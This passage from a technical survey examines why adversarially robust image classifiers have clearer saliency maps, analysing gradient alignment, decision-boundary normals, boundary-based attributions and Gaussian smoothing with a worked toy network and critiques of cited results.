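With more than two classes there is a choice of gradient. Only differences between scores affect the label: adding the same function to every class score changes each saliency map and leaves every decision as it was. Etmann and colleagues therefore also define a binarised alignment α†. It uses the gradient g† of the predicted class's score minus the score of its nearest competitor, where "nearest" means the class that attains the linearised robustness. (This difference gradient is also the normal of the boundary between the two classes.) With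 β† for the difference of the two bias terms, the triangle inequality gives

linearised robustness ≤ α†(x) + |β†| / ‖g†‖.

Replacing α† with the ordinary alignment α adds an error term, ‖x‖ times the distance between the two gradients, each scaled to length 1. The ordinary saliency map is the one people look at, so the explanation of its appearance depends on this error being small.

The inequality bounds robustness from above, so if the bias term is small, a robust network must have high alignment, but high alignment doesn't guarantee robustness. The table shows how the signed linear part, ⟨x, g⟩/‖g‖, combines with the bias part, β/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of f.

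| Network and input | Linear part | Bias part | Linearised robustness | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network at (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.775 |
| Example network at (1, 0.7) | −0.675 | 0.750 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Version without biases at (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

At (1, 0) the example network has a score of 1.1, of which 0.1 comes from the input and 1 from the output bias. Dividing each part by the gradient's length of 0.1 gives an alignment of 1 and a bias part of 10. The bound of 11 holds with equality, and 10 of the 11 comes from the bias. Because the input has length 1, an alignment of 1 is the highest possible there. By this measure the saliency map matches the input perfectly, even though it misses the feature that decides the label.

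At (1, 0.7) the two parts have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The alignment alone is nine times the linearised robustness, and the bound is 1.42, about 19 times the linearised robustness.

### Measurements on digits and photographs

Etmann and colleagues tested how closely real networks follow the linear case by training series of networks that differed only in the strength of a gradient penalty. For MNIST they trained 16 small convolutional networks, with penalty weights from 10 to 180,000. For ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with seven penalty weights from 10⁴ to 10⁷. They attacked 1,000 validation images per model in three ways: a search along the gradient, PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to look for the smallest successful perturbation.

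Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, regardless of which attack was used to estimate robustness. Alignment rose more than proportionally with robustness on ImageNet, but levelled off in the most robust models on MNIST.

In an MNIST model, images with higher alignment also had higher linearised robustness, but in the ImageNet models the two showed no visible correlation across individual images. On both datasets, linearised robustness correlated tightly with the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, so a failure of linearisation does not explain the difference. The example network's 14-fold error is therefore not typical of these models, although the attack distance is only an upper bound on the true radius.

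Etmann and colleagues offer a statistical explanation of the ImageNet medians. In their ImageNet model, the median of the signed product ⟨x, g⟩/‖g‖ was approximately zero. So for about half the images, the gradient of the predicted class pointed away from the image, and scaling the image up would, to first order, lower that class's score. Because alignment ignores the sign, a higher median alignment means only that the products lie further from zero, in either direction.

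A further doubt is that on ImageNet the gradient map is almost perpendicular to the image, even at the highest alignments reported. Etmann and colleagues plot medians of up to about 400 for both alignment and robustness. Pixel values must then be on a scale of roughly 0 to 255, since on a scale of 0 to 1 a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels cannot be longer than 388. If the centred pixel values have a typical size of 60, an image has a length of about 23,000, and an alignment of 400 means a cosine of 0.017, or an angle of 89 degrees. This is still well above chance, since a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The small cosine also follows from the linear theory, where alignment equals the robustness radius, because even a robust network's radius is a tiny fraction of the length of a photograph. People probably recognise edges in the right places in these maps, and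 those edges have little effect on the overall inner product. The cosines are much larger on MNIST, where a digit has a length of about 9 on the 0 to 1 scale and the plotted alignments of 2.5 to 4.5 correspond to cosines between 0.3 and 0.5.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures resemblance differently, by comparing the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The overlap was also low, at chance level for standard networks and slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

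The bias term accounts for much of the contrast between the datasets. In the ImageNet series, the linear part's share of the score difference rose from about 40% in the least robust model to almost 100% in the most robust. Alignment therefore grew both because the radius grew and because the networks became more like the homogeneous case, in which alignment equals the radius. On MNIST, the share was close to 100% until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4. It then fell quickly below 50%, at about the point where alignment levelled off. The strongest penalties apparently made these small networks gain distance from the boundary through larger bias terms, as the example network does at (1, 0).

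Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes ImageNet models more linear, which would explain the growing share. They used only this penalty to make networks robust, so the curves may look different under adversarial training.

### Where zero lies on the pixel scale

The division into a linear part and a bias part depends on how the image is encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then adjusted its first-layer biases to create a second network that takes the same digits encoded from −1 to 0. The two networks make identical predictions and have identical gradients for corresponding digits, but their gradient × input maps differ. A suitably chosen shift can even make the map of a digit show a hand-drawn cat.

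Alignment depends on the sum of the gradient × input scores, so it also changes when a constant is added to a feature, while the robustness radius stays the same. In the example network, suppose the first feature is recorded as u1 = x1 + 10. The function becomes 0.1·u1 − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.5), the input (1, 0) becomes (11, 0), and the alignment rises from 1 to 11 with no bias part left. If u1 = x1 − 1 instead, the input becomes (0, 0), the alignment is 0 and the bias part is 11. The alignment and the bias part add up to 11 in all three cases, and only this total is a property of the classifier.

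Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on shifts, colour space and normalisation. They also note that where the background of an MNIST image is exactly zero, the gradient contributes nothing to the inner product, even if the network relies on the absence of ink there. Comparisons between models with the same encoding remain meaningful, so the finding that the medians rise still holds. But the level of alignment and the bias's share would be different if black were not encoded as zero.

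One of the bounds removes the bias term by evaluating the alignment at a shifted input, ξ = x + (β†/‖g†‖²)·g†. For the example network at (1, 0), ξ is (11, 0), the same point as the first re-encoding produced. The shift is the same for all images in an affine classifier, but each linear region of a ReLU network has its own shift, so no single re-encoding removes the bias everywhere.

### Classifiers that use each training input as a template

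*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which alignment is perfect at every training input. The rows of the Jacobian matrix J are the gradients of the C class scores. A classifier is normal-aligned if, at each training input xᵢ, every row of J is a multiple of xᵢ. The classifier then works like a matched filter in radar, which compares a signal with a stored copy of the signal it is meant to detect.

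Their first theorem shows that the classifier with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned if the loss is convex, non-negative and differentiable, the squared sizes of the Jacobian and the offset add up to at most a fixed amount at each training input, and the dataset is "sparse". This is because any part of a gradient perpendicular to xᵢ uses up some of the permitted size without affecting the score at xᵢ, so it is best for the whole gradient to point along the input.

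The condition on the loss is mild, since cross-entropy and squared error both meet it. The limit on size is less natural, because ordinary training does not impose it and weight decay does so only indirectly, by shrinking the weights.

Sparsity, the most demanding condition, requires the model class to contain normal-aligned classifiers whose loss on each example can change independently of the others. This comes close to assuming that the network can memorise each example separately. Walker and colleagues show that one hidden unit per training example is enough. For inputs of length 1, unit i has weights xᵢ and a bias of −(1 + m)/2, where m is the largest inner product between xᵢ and any other training input, so the unit is on for xᵢ and off for all other training inputs.

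The construction also shows that perfect alignment can coexist with very low robustness. If m is 0.98, the unit's output at xᵢ is 0.01, and the next weight must be 100 to produce a score of 1. The gradient at xᵢ is 100·xᵢ, which is perfectly aligned with the input, but moving the input by 0.01 switches the unit off and brings the score to zero, even though the nearest other training input is 0.2 away. In the decomposition, the unit's output of 0.01 is the sum of a linear part of 1 and a bias part of −0.99.

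A second theorem bounds the robustness of affine maps that classify x correctly and whose bias part is at most λ for every competing class. No such map can have a robustness radius above ‖x‖ + λ at x. A map reaches this bound only if its gradient differences are parallel to x and its bias part equals λ, with a sign that favours the correct class. Walker and colleagues conclude that the classifier from their first theorem achieves maximal local robustness.

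That last step holds only for one value of λ. In the first theorem's solution, the offset of each class equals the multiple of xᵢ in its row, which fixes the bias part at 1/‖xᵢ‖. If λ is larger, other permitted maps are more robust. If the network has no biases, λ is 0 and the theorem reduces to the linear case of Etmann and colleagues, in which the largest possible radius is ‖x‖, the distance to the all-zero image.

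Some limit on the bias is unavoidable, because a constant function is perfectly robust. Walker and colleagues argue that weight decay provides this limit by keeping offsets so small that the network needs non-zero gradients to separate the classes. Their inequality requires the margin between class scores to exceed a multiple of the largest offset, but weight decay does not guarantee such a margin. In a test on 1,000 MNIST digits, gradients shrank to zero only under a strong penalty on their size, and accuracy then fell sharply.

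Like linearised robustness, the theorem concerns the local affine map. The example network at (1, 0) meets every condition with λ = 10. Its gradient is parallel to the input, and its linearised robustness is 1 + 10 = 11, the maximum, but its true radius is only 0.775.

Normal alignment would make saliency maps less informative. At a training image, the map for every class would be a multiple of the image. With cross-entropy, the multiple is positive for the correct class and the same negative number for all the others. For a picture of a dog and a ball, the "dog" and "ball" maps would differ only in sign and scale, so they could not show which part of the picture supports which class.

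### Does raising alignment produce robustness?

The first theorem motivates penalising the size of the Jacobian at the training inputs. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced this penalty to speed up grokking, in which test accuracy or robustness improves long after training accuracy has levelled off. In the 2026 experiments, an MNIST network reached 80% test accuracy after an average of 329 epochs with GrokAlign and 2,070 without it.

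The 2025 paper reports robustness results for a convolutional network without biases, trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. With GrokAlign, both alignment and accuracy under AutoAttack (changes of up to 4/255) improved during training. With weight decay alone, alignment stayed low and robustness declined. But GrokAlign both turns the gradients towards the input and shortens them, and shorter gradients alone move the linearised boundary away if the scores stay the same. Etmann and colleagues had warned of this confound when they suggested a penalty on the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image. Walker and colleagues compared such a penalty with GrokAlign on MNIST and found GrokAlign more effective for both alignment and robustness, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction because GrokAlign also changes the gradients' length.

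Other results in the two papers limit how far normal alignment can explain the maps of robust image classifiers. On a subset of 2,000 MNIST digits, stronger data augmentation (rotating, shifting and adding noise to the images) reduced alignment, as expected if alignment reflects the memorising of separate examples. In the grokking experiments on MNIST, Walker and colleagues measured the cosine between training inputs and the rows of the Jacobian. With cross-entropy, the cosines ranged from −0.25 to 0.28 for the ordinary network, from −0.25 to 0.27 after adversarial training, and from −0.51 to 0.48 with GrokAlign. Adversarial training barely changed alignment, but the version they used perturbs inputs with noise scaled to the training accuracy, so the result may not carry over to training against PGD.

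Their artificial XOR task shows why more alignment is not always better. Each input has 40,000 features. The label is the product of the first two, which are +1 or −1, and the rest are noise of size 0.05. A gradient that uses only the two informative features has a cosine of 0.14 with the input, while a perfectly aligned gradient would have 98% of its squared length in the noise features. In the experiment, alignment rose as the network generalised and again as it became robust to noise in the irrelevant features, but it can exceed 0.14 only if the network is somewhat sensitive to that noise.

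Two methods directly train a classifier's gradient to resemble an image. One of them, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), passes the Jacobian through a small adaptor network and trains the classifier until a second network cannot distinguish the result from a real image. Because the adaptor can transform the Jacobian, the raw gradient need not align with the image. The method also adds noise to the training images, which may itself improve robustness.

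*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) instead maximises the cosine similarity between the input and the loss gradient, and does the same for the features in later layers. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity at the input reached about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images. The table compares the resulting network with an adversarially trained one on test images that all the compared networks classified correctly.

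| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| APGD, which adapts its step size | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| APGD aimed at a chosen class | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |

DeepDefense's large gains under most attacks disappear when APGD targets a particular wrong class. Judged by accuracy under the strongest attack, DeepDefense is less robust than adversarial training, though far better than no defence. Lin and colleagues report accuracies of 86% to 88% under AutoAttack for every network. That cannot be right for the ordinary network, because AutoAttack includes APGD, which alone reduced that network's accuracy to 0.1%.

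They argue theoretically that a perturbation perpendicular to the input cannot change the loss to first order if the gradient is parallel to the input. This is true only inside the linear region. The example network's gradient at (1, 0) is parallel to the input, which shows that this alignment can guarantee very little robustness.

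## The gradient as the normal of the nearest decision boundary

Wang and colleagues compare the gradient with the normal of the nearest piece of decision boundary, rather than with the image, as alignment does. They argue that robust networks have clearer saliency maps because their gradients are closer to that normal.

Wang and colleagues start with a two-class linear classifier that labels x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane with normal w. Many other directions also raise the score, but in their view only the normal explains the classification faithfully, because it describes the boundary. For this classifier, the saliency map, SmoothGrad and the integral inside integrated gradients all return w.

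The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, each with its own normal. Wang and colleagues propose using the normal of the piece nearest to the input. This choice makes geometric sense because the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to the piece where it lands, so it points along the normal or directly against it. (If it lands on a fold between two pieces, there is no single normal.) In the example network at (1, 0), the smallest perturbation is about (−0.02, 0.77), a negative multiple of the normal (0.1, −4).

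### Proposition 1 and its premises

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, call an attribution map (λ, δ)-locally robust at x if its local Lipschitz constant within a distance δ of x is at most λ. Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues applies this condition to the saliency map g. Let x′ be the nearest point on the decision boundary, let n be the normal there, and suppose that x′ is within δ of x. Then

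‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

The result follows directly because the normal n is the gradient at x′, and the condition already limits how far the gradient at x′ can differ from the gradient at x.

This is correct when a single score f separates two classes. With more classes, the normal of the boundary between classes c and s is the gradient of f_c − f_s. The proof uses the gradient of one output, which can point in a different direction. Suppose the example network's f is the difference between two class scores, f₁ = f + 5·x1 and f₂ = 5·x1. The boundary and its normal (0.1, −4) stay the same, but the gradient of f₁ at the boundary is (5.1, −4), about 50 degrees from the normal. The proposition remains true if g, n and λ all refer to f_c − f_s, where s is the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. However, saliency maps usually show the gradient of f_c alone.

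The second difficulty is that λ can be large. If the ball around x includes a border of the linear region, λ is at least the size of the gradient's jump there divided by the distance to the border. For the example network at (1, 0), λ is 8 and the decision boundary is 0.775 away, so the bound on the difference between the gradient and the normal is 8 × 0.775 = 6.2. The actual difference between the gradient (0.1, 0) and the normal (0.1, −4) is 4, and the angle between them is about 89 degrees.

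The proposition therefore holds here but gives almost no information. A bound on the difference restricts the angle only if it is smaller than the length of the longer vector, which is 4.0 here, so a bound of 6.2 allows the gradient to point in any direction. In general, if the nearest boundary lies outside the input's linear region, the bound is at least as large as the jump at the nearest border.

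The bound also depends on δ. At (1, 0.7), the boundary is 0.075 away and the border is 0.2 away. Any δ between these two values gives λ = 0, so the gradient must equal the normal, and it does. With δ = 0.3, the ball includes part of the border, so λ rises to 20 and the bound rises to 1.5, although the true difference is still zero.

Robustness moves the boundary farther away, which by itself loosens the bound. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the nearest boundary point found was on average 0.548 away for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 2.617 away for an adversarially trained one. λ would have to fall by a factor of more than about 4.8 for the bound to tighten. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models with robust predictions tend to have stable attribution maps, which would make λ smaller. They also prove a related result for one-layer networks under Gaussian smoothing.

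### When the gradient equals the normal

When the linear region containing the input x reaches the nearest decision boundary, the gradient of the score difference at x is exactly the normal of that piece of boundary. This holds whenever the linearised robustness d_D is no larger than d_B, the distance from x to the region's border. Croce and colleagues compute d_B without a search, as the smallest value of |uⱼ(x)| / (dual norm of ∇uⱼ(x)) over all hidden units j, where uⱼ(x) is the input to unit j's ReLU.

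Ordinary training rarely produces this situation, so Croce and colleagues add a penalty, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR), to the loss:

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

Here d_D is negative if the network misclassifies x. The constants γ_B and γ_D are the distances beyond which the penalty stops. The first term pushes the borders of the linear region away from the input, and the second does the same for the linearised decision boundary. In practice, training begins by averaging each term over several of the nearest hyperplanes and gradually reduces their number.

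With γ_B = γ_D = 1, the penalty for the example network at (1, 0) is 0.5, all of it from the first term. Unlike the gradient penalty, MMR would therefore move the border away from the input. Moving the border from x2 = 0.5 to x2 = 1 increases the robustness radius from 0.775 to 1.27, but the nearest boundary still lies beyond the border, and the gradient at (1, 0) is still almost perpendicular to the boundary's normal. Larger regions help the gradient match the normal only if they include the boundary. Croce and colleagues note that choosing γ_D smaller than γ_B makes such regions more common.

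The table shows the share of test images for which d_D ≤ d_B, measured in ℓ2.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | With MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
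| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |

On traffic signs, the penalty made nearly every gradient in the fully connected networks an exact boundary normal. The test error of the network with one hidden layer even fell slightly, from 12.27% to 11.15%. The condition is harder to meet in the convolutional networks, because they have many more units and a single unit close to switching is enough to put a border of the linear region near the input.

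A gradient can still be close to the normal if the borders between the input and the decision boundary change it only slightly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives some evidence for this. In networks trained by several different robust methods, a significant fraction of the ReLUs provably kept their state for every ℓ∞ perturbation up to a given size. The more units keep their state between the input and the boundary, the fewer terms in the gradient can change. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input, so the network behaves more linearly.

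### Computing attributions at the boundary

If the gradient at the input is a poor estimate of the normal, one can compute the gradient at the boundary instead. Wang and colleagues define two attribution maps that do this. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is ∇f_c(x′), where c is the class of x and x′ is the closest adversarial example to x. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) is the integrated gradients map of x with x′ as the baseline.

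In the example network at (1, 0), the BSM is (0.1, −4). About BIG, 35% of the straight path from x′ = (0.98, 0.77) to the input lies above the border, and the resulting attribution is about (0.002, 1.098). Both maps correct the saliency map's mistake and give the second feature much more weight than the first.

If the linear region reaches the boundary and f is the score difference with gradient w, BIG has a closed form. The path from x′ to x is parallel to w, and the score of feature i is

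f(x) · wᵢ² / ‖w‖².

In this case BIG is the squared gradient, rescaled. All its scores are positive, and a few large entries stand out more than in the gradient. Both effects can improve a map's results on localisation measures, even though BIG contains no information beyond the gradient here.

Finding x′ exactly is NP-hard, so Wang and colleagues run PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and APGD, and keep the closest adversarial example. The search succeeded for at least 98.7% of images on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it succeeded for only 72.1% with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 74.1% with the ℓ2-trained one. When the search fails, their procedure returns the last point of the PGD attack, which is not an adversarial example, so the gradient there may not be normal to a decision boundary.

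Even a successful attack may not find the nearest boundary. Croce and colleagues compared the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations with the exact shortest ones for 12,596 traffic signs. The attack's perturbation was at least 10% too long for 18.5% of the test set, and 235% too long in the worst case.

### How close the gradient comes to the normal

Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the saliency map and the BSM for ResNet-50 networks, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly. The robust networks in the table were trained adversarially with ℓ2 perturbations, with ε = 3 on ImageNet and ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The cosine distances (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two maps) come from their slides for the paper.

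| Network | ℓ2 distance between gradient and BSM | Cosine distance | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8.48 | 0.28 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet, robust | 0.41 | 0.13 | 2.617 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 59.96 | 0.44 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 1.23 | 0.05 | 1.096 |

On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance falls from 8.48 to 0.41, a factor of about 21. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations reduces it less, to 2.25 for ε = 4/255 and 1.61 for ε = 8/255. But neither vector is normalised, so dividing all of a network's scores by 20 would also divide this distance by 20 without changing any decision or direction.

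Robust networks have much shorter gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report an average ℓ1 length of 3,013 for the loss gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. Cosine distance is the better measure because it ignores this difference in length. On ImageNet it falls by only about half, as the angle drops from about 44 degrees to about 30. On CIFAR-10 the angle drops from about 56 degrees to 18.

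If the gradient and the BSM had equal lengths, the change in angle would account for a factor of about 1.5 in the reported fall in distance on ImageNet, and shorter gradients for the remaining factor of 14. On CIFAR-10, the factors would be 3 and 16. By this rough estimate, most of the fall is due to shorter gradients. The directions also become closer.

In the robust CIFAR-10 network, the gradient turns by about 18 degrees over a distance of 1.1 to the boundary, compared with 56 degrees over only 0.12 in the ordinary network. The robust network is therefore much closer to linear around its inputs. Failed boundary searches cannot explain this result, because almost all the CIFAR-10 searches succeeded. The BSM uses the gradient of a single class score, so these angles measure how far that gradient turns on the way to the boundary, which may differ from its angle to the true normal.

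In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) asked whether robust models are more linear or merely have smaller gradients. They define the normalised curvature of the loss as the size of its second derivative divided by the length of its gradient, so rescaling the loss does not change it. For a small step, the relative change in the gradient is at most about the step length times the normalised curvature. This bound is a scale-free counterpart of Proposition 1.

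They tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with a very sharp smooth approximation so that second derivatives exist. Adversarial training made the network flatter, reducing the average gradient length from 19.7 to 8.0, and straighter, reducing the normalised curvature from 271 to 64. But the bound is still weak at the scale of real attacks. With a curvature of 64, it restricts the gradient's direction only for steps shorter than about 0.016, while the training attacks had a size of 0.1.

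The same experiments show that a network can have low curvature without being robust. A network trained for low curvature reached a normalised curvature of 70, close to that of the adversarially trained network, but still had a gradient length of 22. Under attacks of size 0.1, it classified 39.7% of images correctly, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary network and 64.7% for the adversarially trained one. The decision boundary can therefore be very close to an input even when the gradient is nearly constant around that input.

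Curvature at the input may also differ from curvature along the rest of the path to the boundary. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found almost equal normalised curvature at clean images in two robust Swin Transformers, one trained adversarially and the other with a gradient penalty. But along the direction of an attack, curvature rose much more in the network trained with the penalty.

### Does closeness to the normal make maps clearer?

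Wang and colleagues tested localisation on the same ImageNet photographs, each with a box around the object. In the table, the in-box share is the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the box. Loc. is the area of overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores, divided by the total area the two together cover. The positive share is the sum of positive scores inside the box divided by the sum of absolute scores there.

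| Map | In-box share, ordinary → robust | Loc., ordinary → robust | Positive share, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| BIG | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.87 → 0.92 |

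For the plain gradient, robust training raises the in-box share from 0.47 to 0.60 but leaves Loc. at 0.33, probably because Loc. depends only on the signs of the scores. If the signs were random, the expected overlap for a box covering a share b of the image would be about b/(1 + b), which is 0.33 when the box covers half the image. The positive share of 0.50 also suggests that positive and negative scores remain balanced after robust training. Robust training thus concentrates large scores on the object without making them mostly positive. If the boxes do cover about half the image on average, the in-box share of 0.47 before robust training is no better than chance.

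The BSM results count against the proposed explanation. If maps became clearer because the gradient moved closer to the boundary normal, using the gradient at the boundary should improve the ordinary network's maps. But that network's saliency map and BSM have the same in-box share, 0.47, and in the robust network both have 0.60. Robust training has therefore also changed the gradients at the boundary, and their new direction explains the improvement better than the smaller gap does. The failed boundary searches and the use of a single class score weaken this test.

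Wang and colleagues conclude instead that an explanation should combine several nearby pieces of the boundary, as BIG does. BIG localises better than the BSM in both networks, but part of its advantage may come from multiplying the gradient by x − x′, which makes the scores mostly positive and emphasises the large ones, as in the closed form above. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference point may explain some of BIG's high positive share. Comparing BIG with the squared gradient would show how much BIG gains from the additional boundary pieces, but they did not include the squared gradient among their eight maps.

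The other evidence comes from comparing images within the ordinary network. The closer an image's gradient was to its BSM, the higher its in-box share tended to be, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.40 for Loc. but −0.19 for the positive share. Closeness is again the unnormalised ℓ2 distance, so images with short gradients count as well aligned whatever their direction, and the correlations may partly reflect gradient length.

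### Using an adversarial example as a baseline

BIG also removes the need to choose a baseline by hand. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero even if the classifier relies on them, and a white baseline does the same to white pixels. BIG uses the nearest adversarial example as its baseline, which depends only on the classifier and the input. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) makes the same argument for adversarial baselines, and *MFABA* (2023) develops a faster boundary-based method from a second-order expansion of the loss.

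Sundararajan and colleagues warned against adversarial baselines in their original paper on integrated gradients. Their example is a picture of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If this picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph could contain artefacts of the altered picture. They recommend a baseline that conveys no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input.

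BIG uses a slightly changed copy of the input as its baseline, rather than an unrelated image. But it multiplies every score by the adversarial perturbation x − x′, so a noisy perturbation can still make the map noisy. BIG also shows which small changes would alter the label, whereas attribution from a black baseline shows the evidence behind the whole class score. BIG can therefore assign low scores to an object that is essential to the class if no small perturbation of the object's pixels affects the decision.

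Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which adds up gradients along the steps of an attack instead of along a straight line. Such a path can give identical features different credit. For the function min(x1, x2), a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first increases x1 gives all the credit to x2. When Wang and colleagues used only PGD to find the boundary, BIG had an in-box share of 0.54 in the ordinary network and 0.76 in the robust one, compared with 0.48 and 0.64 for AGI.

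They also checked one case by changing the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a black dog and a white dog as "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave substantial credit to the white dog, while BIG gave more to the black one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", and removing the white dog left it unchanged. BIG therefore gave more credit to the dog that the label depended on, which is direct evidence of faithfulness, but only for a single image.

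## What Gaussian smoothing does to the gradient

SmoothGrad averages gradients from many linear regions around the input, so it can pick up a boundary that the plain gradient misses. Averaging also makes the map change gradually as the input changes. Wang and colleagues use this gradual change to argue that smoothing brings the map closer to the boundary normal. Their argument involves two smoothed classifiers, one that averages scores and one that counts votes, and the difference between them is important.

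### The averaged score

With z again standing for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the averaged score is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)],

where E stands for the mean over the noise. SmoothGrad, as mentioned earlier, is the exact gradient of this function:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + z)].

To prove it, move x by a small step t along coordinate i and divide the change in the averaged score by t. The result is the mean over z of

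(f(x + z + t·eᵢ) − f(x + z)) / t,

where eᵢ is the unit vector for that coordinate. As t shrinks, this quotient approaches the partial derivative of f at x + z, unless x + z lies on a border between linear regions, which has probability zero. A ReLU network has finitely many regions, so its gradient has a maximum length L and the quotient is never larger than L in absolute value. Under these conditions the dominated convergence theorem lets the limit and the mean change places, which gives the formula.

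In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues prove the same identity through Stein's lemma, which gives a second expression for the map:

∇f_σ(x) = E[z·f(x + z)] / σ².

They assume that the score is bounded, but the proof above does not need this. The second expression contains scores but no gradients, and it gives the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the noisy copies' scores on the noise. These coefficients are the SmoothGrad map. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad equals C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the input. SmoothGrad therefore gives the slope of the best linear fit to the score over a neighbourhood whose size depends on σ, while the plain gradient gives the slope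 at one point.

The identity fails for functions that jump. Suppose the label is coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The label's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its average over noisy copies of x is also zero. But the share of noisy copies with a positive label changes as x moves. SmoothGrad does not measure how this share changes, although the share decides a majority vote.

### The majority vote and its certificate

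Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, study the classifier that returns the label most often given to noisy copies of the input. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The majority-vote classifier returns A at every point closer to x than

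R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes this becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-class proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p_A. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, the one that gives it to the fewest noisy copies of x + r is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to r. The argument for this is similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. For that classifier, the share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖r‖ is less than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Because this worst case can occur, the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. If the original classifier is linear, the vote always agrees with it and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

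The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to models of any size. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' majority-vote classifier was 67% accurate, and it classified 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it was 44% accurate and classified 12% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

In practice one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which limits the radius one can certify. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993. This certifies a radius of 3.8σ, so one can't certify a large radius with a small σ, however robust the network is.

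The certificate depends only on labels. Doubling a two-class network's score wherever it is negative leaves every label unchanged, so the vote and its certificate stay the same, but the averaged score falls and its gradient changes. The vote's certificate therefore does not guarantee the sign of the averaged score. It also does not limit how much the SmoothGrad map can change, so certifying the map requires a separate argument.

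### One neuron, solved exactly

For a single neuron, ReLU(⟨w, x⟩), the smoothed gradient has a closed form. The noise adds ⟨w, z⟩ to the number passed to ReLU, and this is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The gradient at a noisy copy is w if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. SmoothGrad therefore equals w times the probability that the neuron is on:

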